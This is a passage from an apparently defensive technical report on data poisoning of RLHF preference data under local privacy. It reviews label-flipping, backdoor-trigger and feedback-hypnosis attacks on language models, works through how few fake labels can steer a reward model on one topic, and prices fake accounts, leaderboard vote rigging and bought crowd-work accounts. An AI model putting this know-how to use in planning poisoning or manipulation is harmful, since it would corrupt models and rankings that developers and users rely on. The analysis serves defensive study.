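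Fake labels also shrink the score gap by nearly the same proportion whether or not the trainer corrects the labels. With a 5% fake share at ε = 1, output poisoning removes 60% of the gap with the correction and 59% without it. But without the correction, the honest gap is only 0.19. A developer who notices the small gap might compensate by scaling up the rewards or by letting the language model drift further from its starting point during reinforcement learning. Either choice amplifies the fake labels' effect again.

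The trainer would also lose accuracy by ignoring the noise, as Jiang and colleagues found when they trained on uncorrected labels. Ignoring it would not avoid the lower bounds of Cheu and colleagues and of Zhou and Zhang, which hold for any way of processing the reports.

### Experiments with language models

Zhou and colleagues tested the gap between the two settings on GPT2-large, a small language model by current standards. They used GPT-4o to write 1,697 comparisons about personal finance, each with a low-risk and a high-risk response, and defined the low-risk response as preferred. They first trained GPT2-large to imitate the preferred responses, then applied a version of DPO with the shifted and scaled loss. They used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to judge whether GPT2-large gave better answers after DPO than before. The table gives the average win rate over five runs and its standard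 deviation.

| Privacy budget | Fake share | Corruption before the noise | Corruption after the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 10% | 69.6% ± 5.1 | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
| ε = 0.5 | 10% | 64.4% ± 2.8 | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

At ε = 0.5 without corruption, the same method won 65.8% of comparisons. Lying therefore lowered the win rate by about one percentage point, which is well within the variation between runs, and output poisoning lowered it by about seven.

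Those figures fit the arithmetic. In this dataset every honest person would choose the low-risk response, so if 10% of users lie, 80% of the original preference remains after correction, at any ε. Output poisoning by the same share of users leaves 68% at ε = 1 and 49% at ε = 0.5.

The evidence is clearer at ε = 0.5 than at ε = 1. With five runs per setting, the 5.8-point difference at ε = 0.5 is more than three standard errors, while the 4.2-point difference at ε = 1 is little more than one and could be chance. Zhou and colleagues point out that the difference widens as ε falls, as their theory predicts, but a change from 4.2 to 5.8 points is too small to establish with five runs.

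They also compared the corrected loss with ordinary DPO when there was only privacy noise. The corrected loss had a win rate of 65.8%, against 60.4% for DPO, at ε = 0.5, and 59.0% against 55.4% at ε = 0.1. In another test with no privacy requirement, deliberately flipping about 27% of the labels and correcting for the flips beat ordinary DPO on clean labels. Win rates in this experiment therefore reflect more than label quality, and the researchers suspect that the noise reduces overfitting.

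The simulated attacker was weak because it reversed randomly chosen labels without targeting any topic or response. The preliminary training also used the true preferred responses, so the model had already learned from correct preferences before it was trained on any private or fake labels. A real private collection could not provide those responses, and fake labels might do more damage without them.

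Weng and colleagues used the same finance data and model to compare the flip-aware log loss, the corrected log loss and the squared loss at ε = 0.5. All three won about 64% to 66% of comparisons. They repeated the experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety preferences, keeping only pairs with exactly one safe response. They selected 1,697 of these 10,813 pairs, trained on 1,442 and tested on 170 prompts. At ε = 0.5, the randomiser flips about 38% of the training labels, or roughly 540.

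| Loss, at ε = 0.5 | Win rate on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|
| Flip-aware log loss | 61.5% ± 2.8 |
| Corrected log loss | 62.0% ± 2.5 |
| Squared loss | 61.6% ± 2.3 |

The three losses are indistinguishable here, as the theory predicts for privacy noise alone. Weng and colleagues included no fake labels in either experiment, so a collector cannot use these results to choose one loss over another as a defence.

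### When each pair has only one label

Unlike in the 60–40 example, few pairs in a real dataset get more than one label, so an attacker has no vote count to inflate. If the reward model stored a separate score for every response, a fake label would affect only the pair it labels.

In a linear reward model, a fake label on a comparison with feature difference x moves θ along x, which changes the score gap of any other comparison x′ in proportion to x·x′. Comparisons that share no features with the falsely labeled one don't change, and those that share many change almost as much as it does. A neural network spreads the effect in a similar way, but its features also change during training, so a collector can't list in advance which responses a label will affect.

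The reward model's score for a feature therefore depends on a vote count among the comparisons where the two responses differ on that feature. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons with one label each, and in 500 of them exactly one response recommends a particular tax app. Assume also that the recommendation is unrelated to the other features, and that honest people choose the response without it 60% of the time.

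Only the 500 comparisons carry information about the recommendation's weight, because the weight cancels out in the others. The model treats them as one choice with 500 labels. At ε = 1, an attacker needs 47 fake labels to bring the weight to zero, and about 100 to make the recommendation as popular as it was unpopular. The 47 labels are 8.5% of the labels on these comparisons but less than 0.05% of the dataset. At ε = 0.1 per label, five fake labels would bring the weight to zero.

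Noise is also much larger at this scale. At ε = 1, the honest votes lead by 46 on average with a standard deviation of 22, so noise alone gives the recommendation a positive weight about 2% of the time. The attacker needs about 83 fake labels for a 95% chance of success. At ε = 0.1, the average lead is only five votes, and noise reverses it 41% of the time. The attacker then needs about 42 fake labels for the same 95% chance, nearly all of them to overcome the noise rather than the honest lead.

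The number of labels an attacker must supply depends on who chooses the comparisons. If the project assigns them at random, an attacker has to complete about 9,200 tasks to get 47 useful ones, because only one task in 200 involves the tax app. The fake accounts then supply 8.5% of all labels, although they can answer honestly on everything else. If annotators can skip tasks, search for topics or write their own prompts, 47 labels may be enough. A collector should therefore estimate the fake share separately for each sensitive topic and not let annotators choose their comparisons.

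### Linear models, bounded rewards and coverage

The theory accounts for rare features by assuming uniform coverage, which means that every direction in feature space varies by at least ξ across the dataset. Under this assumption, Zhou and colleagues derive corruption terms for linear models of α/ξ for lying and c(ε)α/ξ for output poisoning. In the tax-app example, ξ is at most 500/100,000, or 0.005. Dividing the overall fake share by 0.005 gives about 9%, roughly the local fake share. If honest comparisons never differ in some feature, ξ is zero and the bound is infinite, because fake labels alone determine that feature's weight.

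Zhou and colleagues also have a version that doesn't require uniform coverage. The data need only cover the kinds of responses that a good final model would give, provided the trainer distrusts high scores in poorly covered areas. Ordinary DPO doesn't do this, and its data must cover the responses of every model that training might produce. These bounds concern average reward over all prompts. An attacker who changes the answers about one tax app may barely affect that average, so even a reassuring bound would not rule out a successful attack on one topic.

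Another assumption is that rewards stay within a known range. When nearly everyone prefers the same response, a small error in the estimated share who prefer it means a large error in the score gap. The bounds for linear models therefore include a factor that is about 5 if score gaps can reach 1 and about 150 if they can reach 5. The range also limits how far fake labels can push a score.

Linearity means that the features are fixed in advance and that some set of weights on them describes honest preferences exactly. A reward model that trains only a final layer on a frozen language model meets the first condition but may not meet the second. Weng and colleagues drop the linear form but still assume that one of the models under consideration is right. If none is, an extra error term appears.

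These factors make the bounds too loose to use as forecasts. With 100 features, score gaps of up to 1, ε = 1 and a 5% fake share, the corruption term for output poisoning is at least 55, not counting an unknown constant, but two weight vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart. To get a usable estimate, a collector can apply the 60–40 calculation to each feature of interest, using the number of honest comparisons that differ in that feature and an estimate of how many fake labels could reach them.

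## What poisoning experiments on preference data have measured

A collector can check these estimates against experiments on ordinary preference data, which has no privacy noise. Researchers report attacks that corrupt from 0.3% to 30% of the labels, and much of this variation comes from what they let the attacker do. A fake annotator usually receives assigned comparisons and controls only her own label on each, but few experiments limit the attacker that much.

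### Reading a poisoning rate

Most experiments flip existing labels, which changes the margin between two responses by twice as much as adding labels does. Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, and 60 prefer B. Flipping ten of the B labels produces a tie, which would be reported as a poisoning rate of 10%. Fake annotators who join the 100 honest ones would have to add 20 labels for A to produce the same tie, or 16.7% of the new total of 120.

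Many attackers in these experiments also choose which labels to flip. Fake annotators can't do this freely if a project assigns comparisons at random and takes one label on each. If they do 5% of the tasks, they will receive only about 5% of the comparisons the attacker would have chosen.

A fake annotator has none of the access that these experiments often give the attacker, who can read everyone else's labels and train a clean copy of the model to find out which labels matter most. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) goes further and gives the attacker control of the training platform, which can then flip every label on a chosen topic.

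The number of fake labels an attacker needs also depends on the goal. Changing one narrow behaviour takes fewer than making the model worse in general, because the fake labels only have to outweigh the honest labels that bear on that behaviour rather than those across the whole dataset.

### Getting the same model from fewer flips

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied an annotator who can set labels but cannot change the prompts or responses. They took an existing attack and looked for a smaller set of label flips that would train the same reward model.

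The idea is easiest to see in a linear reward model. Let xᵢ be the feature difference between the two responses in comparison i, and let tᵢ be 1 if the label favours the first response and 0 otherwise. Training settles on weights θ for which

Σ σ(θ·xᵢ) xᵢ = Σ tᵢ xᵢ.

The labels appear only in the sum on the right, so any two sets of labels with the same sum train the same model. The sum has d entries, one per feature, and the attacker can adjust N labels. When N is much larger than d, many sets of labels give the same sum, and the attacker can pick the one that differs least from the honest labels. Kusaka and colleagues find this set with linear programming and then round the result to whole labels.

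In one set of experiments, researchers started from an attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. They trained three language models with DPO on two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 comparisons) and HH-RLHF (160,800 comparisons).

| Dataset and model | Reduction in flips | Added answer length, original attack | Added answer length, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13% | 44% | 40% |
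| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 30% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 20% | 163% | 127% |

As the theory predicts, the attacker saves more flips when there are more comparisons per feature. HH-RLHF has 31 to 52 comparisons per feature, depending on the model, and PKU-SafeRLHF has 14 to 24. On a third dataset, which has 3,820 comparisons and fewer training examples than features, the attacker saved no flips.

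The attack was weaker where it used far fewer flips. On HH-RLHF, the added length fell by half for Phi-3.5-mini with 30% fewer flips, and by about a fifth for Llama-2-13b with 20% fewer. The original attack might have done as well with fewer flips. PKU-SafeRLHF provides better evidence that the new attack needs fewer flips, because the attack kept its added length there, but the reduction in flips was only 8–13%.

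The method also requires the attacker to see the whole labelled dataset and choose freely which labels to flip. Fake annotators who are assigned their tasks can do neither, so the method gives a collector who assigns comparisons at random little reason to lower an estimate of what share of annotators must be fake for an attack to work.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, gave the attacker a harder goal: making DPO produce one particular target policy, meaning a specific probability for every response to every prompt. The developer trains offline, on a fixed collection of comparisons. Yang and colleagues assume a log-linear model, in which those probabilities are determined by features fixed in advance, so flipping a label changes the gradient by the same vector throughout training. The attacker has to find flips whose vectors add up to cancel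 the gradient from the honest labels at the target policy.

One study tested two search methods on small samples from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). In one test, the target was the policy produced by flipping 7 of 50 labels chosen at random, and both methods recovered those seven labels. In a larger test, one of the methods had to find 10 flips among 401 labels. The flip rates of 14% and 2.5% were therefore set by the test design. The tests show that an attacker can find a good set of flips where one exists, but not how many flips a harmful target would need.

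### What the choice of labels adds

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurement of how much an attacker gains by choosing which labels to flip. In *SAFER*, they flipped up to 5% of the labels in a set of about 102,000 safety comparisons and trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on the data. They tested the models on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons with known better answers.

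One version of the attack flipped labels at random. Another chose which labels to flip using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features people can often interpret. This version flipped the comparisons in which the preferred response was most clearly the safer one, as measured by 32 features related to safety.

| Labels flipped | Safety score, 1B model | Safety score, 3B model |
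|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 5%, at random | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| 0.5%, chosen by safety features | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| 5%, chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 75.1 |

About 510 chosen flips did far more damage to safety than 5,100 random ones, so each chosen flip did, on average, well over ten times as much damage. The chosen flips also left the models' scores on ordinary chat almost unchanged, while flipping 5% of labels at random lowered them by about five points.

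The random version is close to what fake annotators can do if they receive random comparisons and always pick the response an honest person would reject. It had no measurable effect on the smaller model's safety score and lowered the larger model's by about a point. Scores varied by about that much anyway. For example, the smaller model scored higher with 0.5% random flips than with none.

An attacker with a specific aim can do better than that without choosing tasks. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a seven-billion-parameter model give longer answers, which cost more when a service charges by length. They flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 330,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on the altered data, and used that model for reinforcement learning.

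The simpler attack flipped the labels of randomly chosen comparisons in which the honest annotator had preferred the shorter response. The stronger attack started with the same pool, discarded comparisons where a flip would greatly disturb a clean reward model, and flipped those with the largest difference in length among the rest.

| Attack | Answers longer than the clean model's | Average length in tokens | Harmful answers |
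|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63 | 7.4% |
| Random among suitable comparisons | 57.1% | 74 | 13.7% |
| Chosen for length difference | 73.1% | 86 | 9.9% |

Without an attack, two similar models would each give the longer answer about half the time, so 57.1% is a modest shift and 73.1% is a large one. The simpler attack nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, which might alert a developer who monitors safety, while the more effective attack was harder to notice.

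Fake annotators could carry out the simpler attack by always picking the longer response. If honest annotators pick the longer one about half the time, about half of the fake labels would match what an honest annotator would have chosen, so fake annotators would have to supply about 10% of the labels to change 5% of them.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, compared selective and random label flips under DPO. They trained a model on clean data, ranked the comparisons by how strongly it favoured the preferred response, and flipped the labels at the top of the ranking. When they changed only labels, flipping 25% this way made the model about as harmful as flipping 50% at random, which removes all the information in the labels.

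Which comparisons matter most also depends on the model. Pathmanathan and colleagues found almost no overlap between the top-ranked comparisons for Llama 2 and those for Mistral and Gemma, two models of similar size. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. An attacker who doesn't know which model the collector will train can't simply reuse a list made for another model.

### Narrow targets need far fewer labels

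The lowest rate comes from *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), who list fake accounts and bribed annotators among the ways an attacker could poison the data. Their attacker wants a reward model to score one target response above all others. To make this difficult, they chose as the target the response that a cleanly trained model scored lowest. They then flipped comparisons in which the losing response most resembled the target.

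In an experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model and 30,000 safety comparisons, flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, was enough to make the target response score at least as high as every other response it was compared with. The experiment was run only once because of the computing it required.

Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the dataset's relatively small number of distinct prompts and responses. Many comparisons therefore involve the target response or one nearly identical to it. Although the 90 flips were a tiny part of the dataset, they were probably a large part of the evidence about the target. The attack on the tax app works for the same reason, since 47 labels out of 100,000 could determine how the model scored a recommendation.

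The poisoning also affected language models trained with the reward model. For another target, chosen at random, such a model produced the target response 93% of the time when 1% of the labels were flipped and 99% when 5% were flipped, compared with less than 1% without an attack. Accuracy on held-out comparisons hardly changed in the reward-model tests, so a collector who checks only overall accuracy would probably miss such an attack.

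Wu, Wang and colleagues found that attacks in other settings required flipping a much larger share of the labels. In simulated robot control, flipping 10% gave the target a success rate of about 90% in one environment but little more than 50% in two others. With Amazon product reviews, flipping 5% was enough for complete success against a neural network, while a linear model required 10%. These results suggest that 0.3% is not a typical threshold, even for narrow attacks.

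Fake annotators also might not be assigned the right comparisons. If they received 5% of randomly assigned tasks, they would get four or five of those 90. Near-copies of the target might give them other useful comparisons, but they would still have to label a substantial share of all comparisons involving the target.

Poisoning can also easily teach a model a habit it rarely shows. In another test, Wang, Wu and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels to favour responses with more exclamation marks. The frequency of exclamation marks rose from 1.7% in the clean model's answers to 76.3% in the poisoned model's. Honest annotators were judging harmlessness, so they had little reason to object to exclamation marks.

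An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt has a certain feature, called the trigger. Wang, Wu and colleagues used questions beginning with "How" as the trigger, so the attacker didn't have to edit any prompts. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70% of those questions and to 54% of the others. The "How" questions made up less than a quarter of the data, so flipping 5% of the dataset's labels meant flipping more than a fifth of the labels on those questions.

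Pathmanathan and colleagues' widely cited figure of 0.5% assumes a stronger attacker, who can add a fixed phrase to the end of chosen prompts and flip the labels on those comparisons. The dataset had 42,537 comparisons, so 0.5% was about 212. They used GPT-4 to rate, from 1 to 5, how harmful the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers were when the phrase was present.

| Poisoned comparisons | After two passes through the data | After five passes |
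|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, at random | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.5%, chosen with a clean model | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 4%, at random | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Poisoning a chosen 0.5% of the data matched poisoning a random 4% only after five training passes, and had barely any effect after two. The 0.5% figure therefore depends on control over prompts, access to a cleanly trained model and repeated training on the same data.

A chatbot user who writes her own prompts can plant the phrase, unlike an annotator who labels supplied prompts. But she can't pick the most influential comparisons from a finished dataset, so her attack would be closer to the random one. That attack had little effect when 1% of the comparisons were poisoned and a clear effect at 4%, or about 1,700 comparisons.

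### Whether the count or the share matters

Collecting more honest data makes a poisoning attack harder if the attack needs a fixed share of the comparisons, because the attacker must then add more poisoned ones, but it doesn't help if the attack needs only a fixed number.

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) proved bounds on the number of new comparisons an attacker must add to an existing dataset. Their attacker has a lot of freedom, since it knows the whole training setup and can write pairs of responses with any feature difference it likes. But it must also bring the whole trained policy close to a target, rather than change one answer. The closest practical attacks are those, such as *Best-of-Venom* (2024), that inject entirely new preference pairs.

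The number of comparisons an attacker must add depends on the size of the original dataset and on how the attacker's target relates to what the honest data already support. Yang and colleagues summarise this number as growing in proportion to the original dataset, so even an attacker who can write perfect comparisons may need a great many.

Yang and colleagues' own analysis of label flips shows why. Let g be the combined pull of all the honest labels at the attacker's target policy, and let b be DPO's scaling parameter. If no response's features have length greater than 1, one flip can change the gradient by at most 2b. Reaching the target exactly therefore takes at least

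‖g‖ / (2b)

flips. If the collector doubles the dataset with similar comparisons, g roughly doubles, and so does the minimum number of flips. The minimum share stays the same.

Changing a whole policy can take a large share of the labels in practice, too. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) tested a defence by flipping 30% of 160,000 SHP labels, choosing the comparisons whose two responses differed most in their features. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of what real attackers do. Without the defence, the trained policy's KL divergence from the clean one, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, was 0.155, so on average at most 28% of the probability had moved to different responses.

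When an attack has a narrow target, only the honest labels that bear on that target affect how many labels the attacker needs. Suppose the dataset with the tax app grows from 100,000 comparisons to a million. If the comparisons involving the app also increase tenfold, from 500 to 5,000, the attacker needs ten times as many useful labels at ε = 1, or about 470. If the app's comparisons stay at 500, the attacker still needs only 47 useful labels, which now make up 0.005% of the dataset instead of 0.05%.

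If tasks were assigned at random, annotators would see the tax app a tenth as often. Fake annotators would then have to do ten times as much work to collect the same 47 labels, and their share of all tasks would stay at about 8.5%. A collector who assigns tasks at random can therefore plan around the share of work that fake annotators do, while one who lets people choose topics has to worry about even a small number of fake labels.

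### The results by attacker power

The table puts the weakest attackers first. The effects use different measures, so only results from the same study are directly comparable.

| What the attacker can do | Study | Model and data | Poisoned | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip labels at random | Shi and colleagues | 1B and 3B reward models, 102,000 comparisons | 5% | Safety score changes by a point or less |
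| Flip random labels that oppose the goal | Wang, Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, 330,000 comparisons | 5% | 57% of answers longer |
| Choose labels for a general effect on length | Wang, Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, 330,000 comparisons | 5% | 73% of answers longer |
| Choose the fewest labels for a similar effect | Kusaka and colleagues | Llama-2-7b, 160,800 comparisons | 3.5% | Answers 87% longer on average |
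| Choose labels using a clean model's safety features | Shi and colleagues | 1B and 3B reward models, 102,000 comparisons | 0.5% | Safety score falls by 8 to 9 points |
| Choose labels that concern one response | Wu, Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, 30,000 comparisons | 0.3% | Target outscores all other responses |
| Choose labels with the largest feature differences | Yang and colleagues | Log-linear DPO, 160,000 comparisons | 30% | KL divergence of 0.155 from the clean policy |
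| Choose comparisons and add a trigger to prompts | Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 42,537 comparisons | 0.5% | Harmfulness of 3.4 out of 5 with the trigger |
| Write new comparisons to impose a whole policy | Nika and colleagues | Mathematical proof | Grows with the dataset | Policy close to the target |

Attacks have different goals, so the poisoning rate they need does not fall steadily as the attacker gains power. Targeting one response takes a rate of 0.3%, while imposing a whole policy may take far more, even for attackers with the most freedom in writing comparisons. For fake annotators with randomly assigned tasks, random label-flipping attacks are the best starting point, although papers usually include them only as a baseline for stronger attacks.

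### Converting the rates to private data

None of these attacks was tested on randomised labels. The closest measurement is a small GPT2-large experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which added privacy noise and then reversed randomly chosen labels. A collector who wants to use the larger experiments has to convert their poisoning rates to account for the randomisation.

Conversion is reasonable when fake annotators push in one direction on whatever comparisons they receive and the outcome depends on the average label. As in the 60–40 example, a label scores +1 if it favours the attacker's goal and −1 if it goes against it. A liar then adds 1 on average, while a fake annotator who skips the randomiser adds c(ε). If honest people split evenly, the required share of fake annotators therefore falls by a factor of c(ε).

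In the length experiment, randomly flipping 5% of the labels corresponded to about 10% of annotators lying. At ε = 1 per label, fake annotators who skip the randomiser could produce the same average shift with 4.6% of the labels (10%/2.16). This is close to the published 5% only because doubling the share and then dividing it by 2.16 nearly cancel out. At ε = 0.5, they would need 2.4% of the labels.

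When honest people nearly all agree, the factor is smaller. Each honest label contributes −1 on average, so a liar in an honest person's place shifts the total by 2, and one who skips the randomiser shifts it by c(ε) + 1. The required share then falls by a factor of

(c(ε) + 1) / 2,

which is 1.6 at ε = 1, 2.5 at ε = 0.5 and 10.5 at ε = 0.1.

Shi and colleagues' random flips can represent fake annotators who skip the randomiser if real annotators mostly agree about safety. A 5% share of these fake annotators would act like 7.9% random flips at ε = 1, 12.7% at ε = 0.5 and 53% at ε = 0.1, where the average label would favour the less safe response. Shi and colleagues tested random flips only up to 5%, so their reassuring result doesn't cover any of these cases.

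If a trusted platform or trainer adds the noise instead, the rates for lying apply unchanged.

The rates from experiments where attackers chose which labels to flip don't convert in this way. Those attackers used honest labels or a model trained on clean ones, and under local privacy no single party has either. Even the collector sees labels that are wrong 27% of the time at ε = 1. Dividing Wu, Wang and colleagues' 90 flips by 2.16 gives 42 labels, few enough that the privacy noise could determine the outcome by itself.

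Poisoning rates from backdoor experiments can't be converted into rates for privately collected data either. Honest comparisons don't contain the planted phrase, so no honest labels contradict the fake ones. The attack's success depends on how many examples the model needs to learn to associate the phrase with harmful answers, and giving each fake report more weight may not reduce that number in proportion. Testing this would require training a model on randomised honest labels and unrandomised fake labels for comparisons that contain the phrase.

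## What fake annotators cost in different annotator pools

To judge the risk of an attack, a collector has to know what a given share of the labels would cost. An attacker who wants a share β needs L = nβ/(1−β) fake labels when there are n honest ones. If each account can submit at most k labels, that takes A = L/k accounts, rounded up. The attack then costs

C = A · a + L · (e − w),

where a is the price of getting one account and keeping it open, e is the cost of producing one label, and w is what the collector pays for it.

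To supply 5% of the data in a survey of a million genuine devices that send one report each, an attacker needs 52,632 fake accounts. In a pool of 1,000 genuine annotators with equal quotas, 53 are enough, whatever the quota. The 5% is only an example, since the share an attacker needs depends on the contest. Tying a 60–40 preference at ε = 1 per label takes 8.5%, or 93 fake accounts in the smaller pool.

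The attacker's share is measured in labels, so the number of fake accounts can be a poor guide to it. Suppose the 1,000 honest annotators give 100 labels each, so the attacker needs 5,263. If the project lets fast workers give ten times the usual number, six fake accounts could supply them. Without any cap, one account could.

Task assignment matters just as much, as in the tax-app example. If a sensitive topic has 500 honest labels, an attacker needs 26 fake ones for a 5% share. If she can choose her topics, she could supply all 26 from one account. Under random assignment, she again needs about 53 accounts.

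### What an account costs

The Google and Hotmail account prices that Cao and colleagues cite date from before 2020. A current source is the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced in December 2025. The index tracks what vendors charge to receive the text message that verifies a new user's phone number, for more than 500 platforms in every country.

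In the year to July 2025, one verification cost $0.26 on average in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. It cost $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. Prices also differ by platform, from $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp. Finished accounts cost more, and DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a Chinese-language shop selling Gmail accounts from about $1.37.

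| Price of one account | Million-device survey, 52,632 accounts | Pool of 1,000 annotators, 53 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $0.03–0.50 (phone-verified Google account, older price) | $1,600–26,300 | $2–27 |
| $0.10 (UK phone verification) | $5,300 | $5 |
| $0.26 (US phone verification) | $13,700 | $14 |
| $1.37 (Gmail account from a shop) | $72,100 | $73 |
| $4.93 (Japanese phone verification) | $259,500 | $261 |

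When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. Many platforms recognise and block the cheap virtual numbers that some vendors use, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. If the attacker also pays for failed attempts, a 21% success rate raises the US price from $0.26 to $1.24 per working account and the cost of the large attack to about $65,000.

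A collector can also refuse new accounts. *How much does a TikTok account cost?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found second-hand accounts for sale in one WhatsApp group for $0.95 to $235. But a minimum account age alone may not raise the price much, because the Gmail shop also sells three-month-old accounts. Requiring a genuine phone for each report would raise it far more, since the attacker would have to buy phones or take over other people's.

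### Users who rate a product's answers

Many chatbots let anyone with an account rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so an attacker pays roughly the prices in the table. At the US price, faking 5% of a million ratings would cost about $14,000 if each account gave one rating, and much less if the developer doesn't cap ratings per account.

An attacker with a narrow goal may need far less than 5%. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user can change a model for everyone using only prompts and votes. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The attacker writes prompts that sometimes produce the answer they want, then upvotes that answer when it appears. After training on this feedback, models repeated invented facts and false financial news, and wrote less secure code.

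One user can have this much influence because few honest users rate answers about an invented fact. As with a planted trigger phrase, few or no honest ratings counter the fake ones, so the size of the whole dataset hardly matters. Randomising the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on users' devices wouldn't help, since the attacker can skip that step. The attack depends on the attacker's own prompts reaching the training data, so it wouldn't work on a project that supplies the responses its users compare. Hillel and colleagues demonstrated the attack in experiments, not on a commercial product.

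### Public comparison sites

By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected more than 82 million votes. Someone would have to add 4.3 million fake votes to make up 5% of the total, but a new model has far fewer votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says the company lists a model after at least 1,000 votes, and typically more. If a model had 1,000 real votes, adding 53 fake ones would make 5% of its votes fake.

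Arena uses these votes to rank models. According to its *How It Works*, it also shares some user feedback with developers to help them build better models, and it gives conversation data to developers who test unreleased models on the site.

Arena's *FAQ* invites users to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, listed the site's protections at the time, including two commercial bot detectors and a daily limit on votes from each internet address. In October 2024 they sent the site 100 queries from a program and voted on the responses, choosing only ties to avoid distorting the data. The bot detectors didn't stop them. A fifth of the responses came from two models whose developer released them two days later, so the site was probably showing new models more often. An attacker who knew a release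 date could use this to collect votes faster.

In a simulation on 55,000 real votes, Zhao and colleagues found that a 10% share of adversarial votes lifted one model from 39th to 28th place and another from 36th to 29th. With a 1% share, the same models rose only two or three places. Careless voters can also distort the ranking, since two of the three models tested moved five places when 10% of the votes were random.

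Because Arena's models are anonymous, someone who wants to promote a particular one first has to recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that building a program to do this costs $440. On a site without defences, that is nearly the whole cost of the attack, because one account can vote without limit. In the paper's simulation, the attacker needed 696 votes to move a model from second to first place, and had to start about 45,000 conversations to cast them because most pairs didn't include that model.

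Defences can make those 45,000 conversations more expensive. If the site allowed 20 per account, the attacker would need 2,250 accounts, costing only $585 at the US verification price. If it ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare the recognition program for each new prompt at about $2.20 a time, raising the cost to $99,000. This second defence wouldn't stop a developer who had hidden a recognisable watermark in the model's text. Min and colleagues also found an attack that needs only hundreds of votes to improve a model's ranking, in which the attacker votes in every pairing, including those without the target model. In one simulation, it raised a small model 15 places, compared with one place under ordinary voting.

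Attacking a reward model through such a site should be easier than attacking the site's ranking. The attacker wants to reward a kind of answer, such as one that recommends a certain tax app, and can see which of the two responses does this without finding out which model wrote it. The attacker also writes the prompt, so a much larger share of the conversations can be useful.

A site can remove this advantage by supplying the prompts. TTS Arena lets visitors compare synthetic voices on prompts they type themselves, but only votes on random prompts supplied by the site affect the public ranking.

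Some people also have a financial reason to rig the votes. Struct, a site that lists prediction markets, shows bets that pay out according to Arena's ranking. One bet, on the score a Claude Mythos model would have when it entered the ranking, had attracted $77,500. A winning bet reduces the cost of an attack, as wages do.

### Open crowd-work platforms

Hundreds of thousands of people do paid labelling and related tasks from home for a few large companies. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how one of these, Outlier, which belongs to the data-labelling company Scale AI, checks applicants. They give a name, address and phone number, upload a photo ID, and supply tax and payment details. Outlier also looks for people who hide their location with a commercial VPN.

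Pay depends on the worker's country, which has created a market in accounts from rich countries. AlgorithmWatch found sellers on Facebook and WhatsApp offering verified accounts for Outlier, CrowdGen and Prolific. One asked for $70, including a connection through a home internet address, which is harder to detect than a VPN. Another offered an Indian account for $25. A third said he prepared ten accounts a day, enough to supply all 53 in less than a week.

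These are asking prices from sellers who may be lying. The reporter who agreed to pay $70 was then charged another $30, never received the account, and ended the deal when the seller demanded $50 more. At $70 each, 53 accounts would cost $3,710. If the project instead collected its 100,000 labels from 100,000 people, with only a phone check, the attacker would need 5,263 accounts, but at $0.26 each they would cost only $1,368. Taking one label per person therefore makes an attack more expensive only if the project can keep its identity checks while recruiting a hundred times as many people.

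If each comparison took five minutes and the work paid $35 an hour, the rate the first seller advertised, the attacker would also earn about $15,350 for the 5,263 labels. One of the reporters offered to pay 40% of an account's earnings to whoever did the work, and several Kenyan workers replied. An attacker who hired people on those terms, and told them which responses to prefer, would pay them about $6,140 and still be about $5,500 ahead after paying for the accounts.

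An attacker could also do the work on other people's accounts. One Kenyan worker said the Canadian owner of the account he used let him keep half the pay. On those terms, the attacker would not have to buy accounts and would be paid for each fake label.

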